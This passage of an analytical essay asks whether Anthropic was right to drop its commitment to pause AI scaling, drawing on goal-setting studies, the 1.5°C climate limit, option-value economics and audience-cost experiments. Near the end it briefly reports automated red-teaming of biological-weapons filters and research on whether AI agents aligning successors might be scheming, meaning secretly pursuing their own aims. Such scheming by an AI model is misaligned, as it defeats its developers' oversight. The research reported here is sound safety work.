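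Locke and Latham found that performance generally rose with the difficulty of the goal, until people reached the limits of their ability or stopped being committed to it. Karnofsky's account of ASL-4 involves both conditions. When people do not yet know how to do a complex task, Locke and Latham found, a demanding target for results can make them do worse than a general instruction to do their best. Asking them to discover ways of doing the task works better. Anthropic's study of how much isolated networks would slow its research has a goal of that kind.

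Most of this research measured how much individuals or small groups produced. *The Paradox of Stretch Goals* (2011), by Sim Sitkin, Kelly See and colleagues, considers whole organisations. It defines a stretch goal as one that is beyond an organisation's present abilities and that nobody there knows how to reach, which fairly describes ASL-4. The paper argues, on theoretical grounds and without new data, that organisations with recent successes and spare resources are best placed to benefit from stretch goals, while those with neither are the most likely to adopt them. Anthropic certainly had recent successes, but it is much less clear whether its security staff had time to spare for experiments.

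Michael Shayne Gary, Miles Yang and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017). They asked people to run a simulated company, giving some a moderate target and others a stretch target. A few of those with stretch targets did very well, but many others quietly adopted a lower target of their own or concentrated on avoiding bankruptcy. On average the stretch targets did not improve performance, but they made the results much more uneven. Quietly adopting a lower target looks a lot like the drift at Anthropic.

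An experiment also supports the worry about honesty. Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), had people make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores than people who had simply tried their best, even when no money was at stake. The effect was strongest among those who had just missed their goal. AI companies can likewise expect the most pressure on their honesty when a model is close to a threshold and the evidence can be read either way.

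These studies mostly support Karnofsky, but they measured only how goals affect the people pursuing them. A public safety goal also gives others a standard to hold those people to, and it may work well as a standard even when it motivates nobody. Climate policy is the longest public test of this.

### The 1.5°C limit

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The figures refer to averages over 20 or 30 years, so a single hot year does not breach either limit.

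Small island states had campaigned for a 1.5°C limit since at least 2009. Hoppmann and Unger (2025), in *What to do with the 1.5°C-target…*, recall that the science behind it was then weaker than the science behind 2°C, and that many scientists were already saying the chance of meeting it was slim when governments adopted it.

The argument for dropping such limits predates the Paris Agreement and began with the 2°C target. Oliver Geden, a German climate policy researcher, argued in *Modifying the 2°C Target* (2013) that an obviously unattainable target can neither inspire people nor guide policy. He expected that governments would have to let temperatures exceed 2°C for a time, choose a weaker target, or have none. David Victor and Charles Kennel wrote in *Ditch the 2°C Warming Goal* (2014) that the target had let governments pretend to act while achieving very little. They wanted to replace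 it with a set of planetary "vital signs", such as ocean heat content. A year later, in the Paris Agreement, governments kept the 2°C limit and added a stricter one of 1.5°C.

Simon Zadek of NatureFinance, a group that works on finance and the environment, argued against the 1.5°C goal in Project Syndicate in 2023. He thinks false hope lets people hold on to a comforting story in which the future looks much like the present without the carbon emissions, and leads them to prepare for the wrong climate. Helping small farmers adopt gentler methods, for instance, might work at 1.5°C, but their way of farming may not survive higher temperatures, and the help could delay their move to something else. This is the kind of misdirected work Karnofsky describes, and it harms poorer people.

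Zadek also hopes that admitting failure would jolt governments into bolder action, as the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic did. This is less persuasive, because in both cases governments were responding to an emergency they could not ignore. An announcement that a target is out of reach is much easier to ignore, and some governments would welcome it as an excuse.

The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj accepted much the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. Writing in Project Syndicate in 2024, he put the odds against staying below 1.5°C at seven to one, even if governments kept every pledge they had made. He argued that the danger and governments' duties under the Paris Agreement both continue after the world passes the limit, and that governments should keep the excess as small as possible and then bring temperatures back down.

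Hoppmann and Unger add that an ambitious target works as a psychological anchor, like a high opening demand in a salary negotiation, and is likely to pull the outcome closer to it. Citizens can also use the target to hold governments to account. Hoppmann and Unger admit that breaching the 1.5°C target will damage credibility, and they want politicians to be frank about the breach and to stop describing 1.5°C as a line between safety and collapse.

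### Overshoot and return

Since it became clear that the world would pass 1.5°C, the limit's defenders have increasingly reinterpreted it to allow "overshoot", in which the world exceeds the limit for a period, perhaps decades, and then returns to it. To return, people would have to cut emissions to net zero, which stops the warming, and then remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they add.

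Andy Reisinger, a New Zealand climate scientist, says in RNZ's *Beyond 1.5* (2025) that returning to 1.5°C is "not entirely infeasible" in the long run. But cooling the air would not regrow glaciers or the West Antarctic ice sheet, or restart an ocean current that had shut down. In The Irish Times' *Overshooting 1.5 degrees*, Hannah Daly, a professor of sustainable energy, calls the overshoot a "climate debt" left to today's young people and later generations. Planting forests to remove carbon takes vast areas of land, and fire or drought can release the carbon again. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air are still at an early stage and need a great deal of energy.

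Overshoot is a reasonable aim, but it also makes it easy to comply with only the letter of the goal. A government can describe almost any plan as compatible with 1.5°C by assuming that someone will remove enough carbon later. Hoppmann and Unger point out that countries are under pressure to make their plans "1.5°C-compatible" but have never agreed on how to judge whether a plan is.

Officials were slow to acknowledge that the world would miss the 1.5°C goal. Delegates at the 2024 UN climate conference rarely mentioned that prospect, though that year was about 1.6°C warmer than pre-industrial times and the first calendar year above 1.5°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme reported that the world could no longer avoid passing the limit, and could only try to keep the time above it as short as possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told that month's conference in Brazil: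 "We have failed to ensure we remain below 1.5 degrees."

In January 2026 the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service reported that global warming averaged 1.47°C in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, and more than 1.5°C over 2023 to 2025. The long-term average was still a little below the 1.5°C limit, but Reisinger expected it to pass the limit within about five years. He said warming would peak at around 1.7°C in the best scenarios still open, and that another five years of delay would raise the peak to 1.8°C.

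### What the limit achieved after experts gave up on it

In 2024 the *Guardian* surveyed 380 senior authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and only 6 per cent expected the world to stay below the 1.5°C limit. Yet the limit had much of its influence after serious doubts had arisen about whether it could be met.

The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, which the Paris conference had requested, made the figure famous. The school strike movement Fridays for Future took it up, as did companies setting their own climate targets and the researchers at Climate Action Tracker, who rate governments against it. In 2025 the International Court of Justice found that 1.5°C is central to what countries are obliged to aim for. The court could hardly have relied on that figure if governments had withdrawn it in 2020 because they expected to miss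 it.

The limit gave campaigners and courts a standard, but its effect on emissions is much harder to show, and nobody has established how much warming it prevented. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from more than 3°C when governments met in Paris. Cheap solar power accounts for some of that drop, and the 2°C limit might have led to the same policies without the stricter one. Coal use still reached a record 8.3 billion tonnes in 2022.

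Even so, keeping the temperature goal has probably had fewer drawbacks than keeping Anthropic's higher goals did. Missing it by a little is better than missing it by a lot, so every reduction in emissions still helps, whereas Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause even if safeguards were nearly good enough. And scientists who do not answer to any one government measure the temperature, so diplomats could avoid discussing the result but couldn't lower it. Anthropic, however, had to decide for itself whether its models had crossed a line.

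It was also easy to keep the climate limit as a goal because no government had to stop doing anything when the world reached it. Anthropic's commitment to pause would have been much harder to keep, which is why it might have protected people in a way the 1.5°C limit never could.

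## The option value of keeping the goal

Keeping a safety goal can make sense even when its drawbacks outweigh the good it does this year. The organisation may learn next year that the goal is reachable after all, and it will want to be able to act on that. Option value is the extra worth of being able to decide after learning more.

The argument for waiting depends on four premises all being true: nobody yet knows whether the organisation can meet the goal, new information on that question will arrive, the organisation can put off its decision until then, and dropping the goal is hard to undo. If there were nothing to learn, for instance, the organisation might as well decide today.

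In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls reasoning somewhat like this in 2023. Some safeguards that seemed unachievable might prove achievable, he thought, because the industry was moving fast and nobody knew how soon powerful AI would arrive. He thought companies could agree on what was desirable, start work, and eventually "figure something out". By 2025 he wanted to drop the implied commitment to pause, though he still thought a breakthrough was possible.

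### Forests, roads and canals

Economists first worked out the argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an area that could be preserved or developed. Development is permanent, but an owner who preserves the land today can still develop it later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

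*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, helps to explain why with the example of a forest. Preserving the forest throughout yields a total of 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low. Preserving it at first and clearing it later yields 140 either way. At even odds, committing now to preserve it forever is worth 190 on average. Preserving it until its ecological value is known, and only then deciding, is worth 230 on average, because the owner can keep the forest if the value is high and clear it if the value is low.

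Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule, which in simplified form is:

E[max(P, C)] ≥ max(E[P], E[C])

P is the value of preserving the forest, C is the value of clearing it, E means the average over everything that might happen, and max means the larger of the two. The left side is what an owner can expect from choosing after the news arrives, and the right side is what the owner can expect from choosing before it. The left side is never smaller, because an owner who has the news can always ignore it.

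The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that, on reasonable assumptions, a company should put off an irreversible investment until the benefits are twice the cost. Their 1982 working paper includes a project whose benefits equal its cost today, so investing now would gain nothing. If the benefits are not expected to grow but typically move by about 14 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 2 per cent, the right to invest later is still worth a quarter of the project's cost.

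McDonald and Siegel apply the same mathematics to scrapping a project, which is closer to dropping a goal. With the figures above, an owner who could get $1 million by scrapping a project should keep it until its value falls to $500,000.

### How long to bear a loss

In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) studied a company that can shut down and start up again, but must pay each time. Suppose a mine costs $10 million a year to run and $20 million to close, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Delaying closure by a year saves the owner $1 million in interest. If revenue were certain to stay at its current level, the owner should close the mine if that level was below $9 million. If revenue might recover, the owner should wait until it falls further, because reopening the mine would also cost money. Dixit found that even small costs of this kind make a significant difference.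 In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that real companies also stay in business for long periods while losing money.

For a public safety goal, a similar exit condition is to drop the goal when

h > rX + A

- h is the holding cost for the coming period.
- X is the one-off cost of dropping the goal, such as lost credibility.
- r is the interest rate for the period, so rX is what the organisation saves by putting off that cost.
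- A is how much better off the organisation expects to be, once the period's news is in, for having kept the goal until then.

People tend to leave out the last term. Bernanke (1980) likewise argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a company should commit to an investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what the company would learn by waiting.

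An organisation can therefore be right to keep a goal that it would be wrong to adopt today, so Karnofsky's wish that the first policy had been less ambitious doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have dropped it once it was in place. To an outsider, though, rational patience looks the same as escalation of commitment. One way to tell them apart is to ask the organisation what information it is waiting for and when it expects to have it.

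The theory sometimes favours quitting early. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a company running a research project with unpredictable results may do best to abandon it quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while still expecting to make a profit. Dixit's result for ordinary businesses may therefore not apply to safety goals, since many of them depend on research.

### A worked example

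Suppose an organisation thinks its goal has a 20 per cent chance of being reachable. If the goal is reachable, keeping it is worth 50. Keeping it for a year costs 6, after which the organisation learns whether it is reachable. Keeping an unreachable goal permanently costs a further 10. Dropping the goal costs nothing and, for now, is assumed to be irreversible. The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of dollars or any other measure that puts safety and money on one scale.

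If the organisation drops the goal now, it gets 0. If it commits to keeping the goal permanently, it can expect −6 + (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 10) = −4. If it waits a year and keeps the goal only if the news is good, it can expect −6 + (0.2 × 50) = 4.

A manager who compares only the first two choices will drop the goal and give up an expected gain of 4. In the exit condition, h is 6, X is 0 and A is 10, so the organisation should wait. It should drop the goal at once if holding it for the year cost more than 10 or the chance of success were below 12 per cent.

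The option is worth 4, which is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. Economists also use the quasi-option value, which is what the news is worth to an organisation that will keep the goal for the year anyway. Here it is 8, because in four cases out of five the news lets the organisation avoid the further cost of 10. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out how they are related. Using 8 as the gain from waiting would overstate that gain by a factor of two.

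### Whether the news comes in time

In the example, a year is long enough to find out whether the goal is feasible. Suppose instead that the organisation has only an even chance of finding out by then, and no chance afterwards. If it hasn't found out by the end of the year, it will keep the goal, because keeping it is worth (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 10) = 2 from then on. Waiting is now worth −6 + (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 0, which is no better than dropping the goal immediately.

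Such news has reached Anthropic at different speeds. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was high, despite a well-funded randomised controlled trial. News about the feasibility of safeguards has sometimes come faster. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible, but by October it had prototypes.

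Evidence on whether alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, is achievable may be the slowest to arrive. Karnofsky points out that some of the main risks may not emerge until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes those risks hard to study beforehand. A company could then keep its goal for years and not learn whether it was reachable until it already needed the safeguards.

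An organisation also has to be able to postpone the decision, which it can do comfortably only until the goal starts to constrain what it does. An outside event may force the decision sooner, as when a run on a currency forces a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate. Anthropic might not have been able to wait long, since it declared its new threshold for AI research met less than nine months after it dropped the old commitment.

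Waiting can also do permanent harm. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that delays unrecoverable spending on climate policy also allows warming that it may be unable to reverse. Karnofsky makes a similar point about the old policy. He wanted other companies to adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps, which he expected to happen slowly, and he thought the old commitments were partly or wholly incompatible with them. Each year of waiting would have delayed the start of that process by a year.

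### If the organisation can bring the goal back

A goal is a statement, so an organisation that drops it can make it again, although the discussion so far has treated dropping it as permanent. McDonald and Siegel note in their working paper that waiting would have no value if a company could always recover the cost of its investment. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, find that a company should keep a fully reversible investment only as long as it earns enough to cover the cost of capital, regardless of what might happen in later years.

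Suppose the organisation in the example will learn whether the goal is reachable even if it drops the goal, and can re-adopt it at a cost of 3. If it drops the goal today, it avoids the holding cost and still has a 20 per cent chance of learning that the goal is reachable, in which case it can re-adopt the goal for a net gain of 47. Dropping the goal is then worth 0.2 × 47 = 9.4, more than twice as much as waiting.

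That result depends on the chance staying at 20 per cent. Suppose the public goal kept engineers working on the problem, and without it the chance falls to 5 per cent. Dropping the goal is then worth only 0.05 × 47 = 2.35, and waiting is better again.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal for good | −6 + (0.2 × 50) − (0.8 × 10) | −4 |
| Drop it permanently | no further costs or gains | 0 |
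| Drop it, with the right to re-adopt, but the work stops | 0.05 × (50 − 3) | 2.35 |
| Wait a year, with the right to drop it | −6 + (0.2 × 50) | 4 |
| Drop it, with the right to re-adopt, and the work continues | 0.2 × (50 − 3) | 9.4 |

In general, waiting is better than dropping the goal with a right to re-adopt it when

(p − q)G + qR > h

Here p is the chance of success if the organisation keeps the goal, q is the chance if it drops it, G is the value of a reachable goal, R is the cost of re-adopting the goal, and h is the holding cost. The first term is what the organisation loses because dropping the goal makes success less likely. The second is the expected cost of re-adopting the goal.

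With the figures above, the first term matters much more. If dropping the goal has no effect on the chance of success, re-adopting it would have to cost more than 30 before waiting was better. If re-adopting it costs only 3, waiting is better once q falls below about 8.5 per cent. Someone who thinks this organisation should wait must therefore believe either that re-adopting the goal would be very expensive or that more than half its chance of success depends on the public promise.

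The organisation might also fail to restore the goal after good news, because managers freed from a burdensome promise may find reasons not to make it again. In the example, dropping the goal is still better than waiting if the organisation would re-adopt it at least 43 per cent of the time. That is not a demanding standard, but a company with impatient investors and close rivals might not meet it.

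Anthropic has given little sign that it plans to restore its old commitment. Karnofsky says that a future version may tighten some of the commitments concerning competitors if the old problems have mostly gone. He also thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and he keeps a private document on what they might be. But he has very little confidence that he could define those circumstances well enough to make a commitment. Restoring the goal could also be slow, since the February revision came a year after he began pressing for it. If it took as long, good news might come too late to be of use.

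Anthropic can still pause without a commitment, as it did when it recently suspended general releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay is meant to give researchers time to develop new protections, and that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with their progress by January. But outsiders can no longer count on such a pause, and that assurance may have been most of the goal's value to them.

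### The promise and the work behind it

A public promise probably matters most to a safeguard's chance of success when many departments have to cooperate, as they did on Anthropic's biological and chemical filters. If Anthropic had dropped the goal behind them halfway through, the chance of success might well have collapsed, as in the 5 per cent case.

The goals for ASL-4 and beyond were not producing much work of that kind. If Karnofsky is right that they distracted staff from more useful projects, dropping them may even have made strong safeguards more likely. In the example, dropping the goal would be worth 11.75 if it raised the chance of success from 20 to 25 per cent.

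The record since February partly supports Karnofsky. Anthropic carried on with its long-shot security projects. Besides the isolated network, it has built a prototype that checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help expose tampering. But it had earlier delayed these projects to put the resources into many smaller security improvements, which it expected to do more good. The delay may have been sensible, and it is the kind of flexibility Karnofsky wanted, but it also suggests that ambitious work is easier to put off when the company doesn't have to pause if the work isn't done.

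### If AI speeds up safety research

A defender of the old policy could argue that this is a strange time to give up on hard safeguards, because AI may soon do much of the research needed to build them. Karnofsky concedes that AI might greatly accelerate safety research and give companies a very good understanding of the risks, but he also sees a real chance that they will have little more than an educated guess.

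There is already evidence that automation can speed up safety testing. Anthropic compared its automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters with the best entries from outside testers in its bug bounty programme. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 and tied one. It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months.

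*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for alignment. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that train other models to avoid a particular fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The agents reliably improved the models' scores on several safety tests with little damage to their general abilities. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the humans had one attempt, while the agents could keep improving their methods against the tests.

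Both results concern problems where people can measure success. Anthropic says that measuring the success of alignment research in general is "enormously challenging". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a more ambitious plan, in which each generation of AI agents helps humans align the next. The work is meant to produce a reliable estimate of the probability that the new generation is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). The plan requires that the first generation not be scheming, and it relies on each generation being only a little more capable than the last. Good scores on tests for known faults don't establish either condition.

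The possibility that AI will make hard safeguards much more feasible is a weaker reason for keeping the public goal than it seems. Anthropic is automating safety research without any promise to pause, so faster research raises the chance of success whether or not the goal stays in force. Suppose it doubles both p and q in the example, from 20 to 40 per cent. Waiting is then worth 14, while dropping the goal and re-adopting it after good news is worth 18.8. The organisation should therefore still drop the goal, provided it is at least about 74 per cent likely to restore it after good news, compared with the 43 per cent required above.

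The same advances also mean the safeguards are needed sooner. An AI system that can do the work of a large team of safety researchers can probably do the work of other AI researchers too, and under the old policy that ability required the strongest protections. Companies may therefore have little time between learning that AI can help them build a safeguard and needing it in place.

Security against states depends on slow preparations by chip makers, builders and governments, which AI research can do less to speed up. If Anthropic's public goal encouraged them to start, dropping it reduced the chance of success even if Anthropic's own engineers carried on as before. Anthropic still recommends the standard to the whole industry, which may preserve some of the effect, but a recommendation gives suppliers less reason to invest than a customer's promise does. This is probably the best argument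 that Anthropic should have waited.

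## What a reversal costs in credibility

An organisation that drops a public goal can lose a lot of credibility or almost none, depending on what people thought it had promised them and how much they had relied on the goal.

### Forecast, plan, condition or promise

"We will keep the risk of catastrophe low" can mean four different things:

- A forecast of what the organisation expects to happen. If it proves wrong, listeners should trust the organisation's judgement less, but it has wronged nobody unless it was careless or dishonest.
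- A plan, meaning what it currently intends to do. Everyone knows that plans change, so the organisation mainly owes people prompt news when this one does.
- A conditional commitment, which holds only while some stated condition does. The organisation breaks it only by walking away while the condition still holds.
- A promise, which invites others to count on the organisation even if it later regrets having spoken.

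In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argues that even without a promise, someone who leads others to expect something must take care that the expectation isn't false if those others stand to lose a lot by relying on it. If it turns out false anyway, that person must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. A promise is stricter, because whoever makes one must normally keep it, even after giving a warning, unless the other person releases them.

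On this view, an organisation that drops a plan may owe people only early notice. If it drops a promise, giving early notice is better than keeping quiet, but people can still fairly hold the broken promise against it.

### What had Anthropic promised?

In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its safety procedures. A critic complained in 2023 that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such objections lazy. Mowshowitz reprints the exchange.

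Oliver Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Habryka had been asking because he thought the company had already broken an earlier understanding that it would not advance AI capabilities. By his account, staff answered that any such understanding had been vague, but that the RSP was explicit and he should hold them to it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

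Karnofsky replies that he always regarded the first RSP as a first version. He says other large projects he had worked on changed almost beyond recognition, and he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change. In 2023 he presented such policies mainly as a route to regulation, and usually mentioned escape clauses. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky, unlike many of his colleagues, had described a weaker kind of commitment all along. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

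Hubinger makes a narrower defence. He says he was explaining where the policy set its limits, and never said those limits could not change. Habryka finds this unconvincing, because a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to much. He argues that the condition that mattered in the end was an unwritten one, whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea.

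The text did allow revision, and Karnofsky's own record seems consistent. But people couldn't tell from the text how readily the company would revise its commitments, so they had to go by what employees said. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who admits that he and others made the commitments sound ironclad, adds that no version of the policy defined "commitment", and that the early ones contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic wrote a revisable plan and many of its people presented it as a promise.

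### People who relied on it

Revising a safety commitment doesn't undo the decisions people made while they believed it. A researcher who joins a company because it has said it will stop if necessary gives up other jobs and improves the company's reputation. A donor or investor may support the company over a more cautious alternative. Legislators may postpone a law because the industry seems to be restraining itself, and may no longer have the votes to pass it when they return to it.

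Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, put a list of such charges to Anthropic. He said the company had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to regulate. He suspected, but could not confirm, that it had also used them to raise money. In answers that Mowshowitz also reprints, Thomas said he expects that staff did dismiss critics in this way. He thinks the RSP played some part in recruitment, though less than the earlier talk of not pushing the frontier. He would not discuss fundraising.

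He disagreed about regulation. The policy was meant to make a law more likely by showing that if-then commitments worked in practice. Precise thresholds turned out to work badly, and the industry benefited from learning this without locking them into legislation. But Karnofsky recalls that when Anthropic published the first RSP, the prospects for strong regulation looked about as good as they ever have, so anyone who accepted a voluntary policy instead of a law gave up the best chance of strong regulation.

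It is unclear how many people relied on the commitment. Aysja, the commenter who had questioned Anthropic's ability to govern itself, wrote that many people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specifics anyone had offered about who had promised what and who had acted on it. His point weakens any claim about the size of the harm, although people rarely record why they took a job or dropped an objection.

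The dates are more awkward for Anthropic. Thomas says many staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025. Anthropic then revised the old policy in March and May, and kept the commitment to pause both times. An internal proposal is not a decision, and no organisation can announce every staff debate. But for about 13 months, people outside the company were relying on a commitment that people inside it knew might be dropped.

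### Why a promise needs a price

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why sensible people may disbelieve a sincere announcement. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, build anyway, and get their dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because its author will want to depart from it later even if nothing unexpected has happened.

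A commitment to pause has the same weakness. It does the most good if everyone believes it beforehand, since that motivates staff and reassures governments. By the time the company reaches the threshold, it has already had those benefits, and only the disadvantage of stopping while its rivals carry on remains. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral commitment was never a good idea, which suggests that Anthropic's was time-inconsistent from the start. Anthropic itself puts more weight on a political climate that turned out worse than it had hoped. If so, the company has a better excuse, because it was responding to new information.

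Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to make rules slow to change, and suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. Karnofsky makes a similar point about the RSP when people ask what a commitment is worth if Anthropic can revise it at any time. He had to push for a year to get this revision through. But outsiders did not know the revision was under way, so the delay gave them little protection. A public notice period would have given them time to look for another job or push for a new law.

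The political scientist James Fearon described a different way to make a commitment believable in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home. Fearon called this political damage an audience cost. In his model, the audience cost rises as the crisis escalates, which makes backing down less attractive and the threat more credible to the other side.

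An organisation can't make a convincing promise that is also easy to abandon. Karnofsky wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz objects that the threat of public anger was what enforced the commitment. Both are describing the same trade-off, but they want different things from it. If critics judged every reversal purely on its merits, good reversals would become easier, but voluntary commitments would reassure only people who already trusted the organisation's judgement.

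### What people conclude about the company

A reversal also changes what people believe about what sort of organisation they are dealing with. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (David Kreps and Robert Wilson, 1982) models such beliefs using a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting a newcomer with price cuts costs the chain more than sharing the market, so an ordinary chain would rather share it. But if newcomers suspect that this chain always fights, an ordinary chain may fight too, to keep them unsure which kind it is.

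Even a very small suspicion that the chain always fights can keep competitors out. Suppose ten possible competitors remain, and each would gain as much from entering without a fight as it would lose in a price war. The first will stay out if it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the chain always fights. But the first time the chain gives way, everyone learns that it doesn't always fight, and it loses that reputation.

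Safety goals are more forgiving, because a principled company may also drop a goal that it can't meet. Suppose outsiders think a company is 60 per cent likely to be principled and 40 per cent likely to be an opportunist that drops any promise once it becomes expensive. An opportunist will usually keep the promise while it costs nothing and drop it late. With invented figures for how often each type does what, Bayes' rule gives the following:

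| What the company does | If principled | If opportunist | Chance it is principled, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the goal | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| Drops it early, with reasons | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Drops it late | 10% | 70% | 18% |

In this example, an early reversal doesn't hurt the company's credibility with people who were unsure about it, because principled and opportunistic companies are equally likely to make one, but a late reversal ruins it. This result depends on opportunists not copying the principled company. If they learn that people forgive early reversals, and 40 per cent of them drop the goal early and 40 per cent late, the estimated chance that the company is principled is 27 per cent after either kind of reversal.

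Critics can read the timing of Anthropic's reversal as opportunistic or not. Anthropic gave up the commitment before any model had triggered the higher requirements, when an opportunist would have had less reason to. But it declared its new threshold for AI research met in November, and an opportunist who expected this would also have wanted to act by about February.

How much credibility a company loses also depends on its past behaviour. Ruben Bloom, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, then pointing to the RSP after that assurance had lapsed. For someone who remembers this, February was the second reversal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, had little trust to lose. He wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had the faintest belief in the RSP.

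### When waiting raises the cost

Yudkowsky's remark suggests a simple way to think about timing. The credibility cost of dropping a goal is roughly

X = R × s

where R is how much people have staked on the goal and s is the probability they still give to the organisation keeping it. If nobody has staked anything, or nobody expects the organisation to keep its word, a reversal does little damage.

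Waiting changes both R and s. R tends to grow as new employees arrive, companies copy the policy and legislators write it into law, while s tends to fall as outsiders notice that the goal is infeasible. If R grows by 30 per cent in a year and s falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the loss of credibility from reversing rises by about 8 per cent. If s falls to 40 per cent instead, the loss is about 13 per cent smaller than at the start of the year.

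This affects how long an organisation should keep a goal. With a constant X of 20 and an interest rate of 5 per cent, putting off the reversal for a year saves 1. If X grows by 8 per cent, the saving disappears and waiting adds 0.6 to the bill. If X shrinks by 13 per cent, waiting saves 3.6. In the exit condition, the term rX becomes (r − x)X, where x is the rate at which the credibility cost grows:

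h > (r − x)X + A

As before, h is the holding cost and A is the value of being able to act on the period's news.

Outsiders' growing doubts make a reversal less damaging only if the organisation is learning at about the same speed as they are, a condition the formula leaves out. If staff reached the same conclusion two years earlier and said nothing, people will hold the silence against the organisation as well as the reversal. This is a small problem with the 1.5°C climate limit, because anyone can read the temperature records. Delay is a bigger risk for a company that knows far more about its own security than outsiders do.

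For Anthropic, s was already low among close observers. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether the RSP would ever force the company to pause, and by April 2026 the odds had fallen to about zero. R was probably still rising. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's staff at more than 5,000, and new investors were about to buy its shares. New staff and investors were less likely than LessWrong's readers to have already discounted the policy, so for them at least, an earlier announcement would have been better.

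### Experiments on backing down

Michael Tomz tested audience costs directly in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked 1,127 American adults to judge a US president's response to one foreign country invading another. Some read that the president stayed out, and 33 per cent of them disapproved. Others read that the president threatened to drive the invaders back with American troops but did nothing when they pressed on, and 49 per cent of them disapproved. The invasion went ahead in both stories, so the empty threat accounts for the 16-point difference.

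The penalty for backing down was larger when the president had gone further beforehand, which fits Fearon's model. It was also larger among politically active people. Anthropic's closest followers are an extreme case of such an audience, and many of them had argued about the RSP for years.

A good explanation helps. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) reports a similar experiment in which some presidents justified the retreat by citing new information. Participants judged those presidents much less harshly, while the president's party mattered little. An organisation that drops a goal should therefore be able to point to something it has learned since it set the goal. Anthropic could point to the politics and to the ambiguous evidence about risk. Its third reason, that one company could hardly provide the strongest safeguards alone, was weaker because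 Anthropic says it suspected as much in 2023.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger noticed a flaw in this kind of experiment. When a president makes a threat and then backs down, people may dislike the threat itself as well as the failure to carry it out. For *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), they added a version in which the president follows through. Comparing the three versions, they found that part of the apparent penalty for inconsistency was a penalty for making the threat, and that the balance between the two varied with people's politics. The older experiments may therefore have overestimated how much people care about consistency for its own sake.

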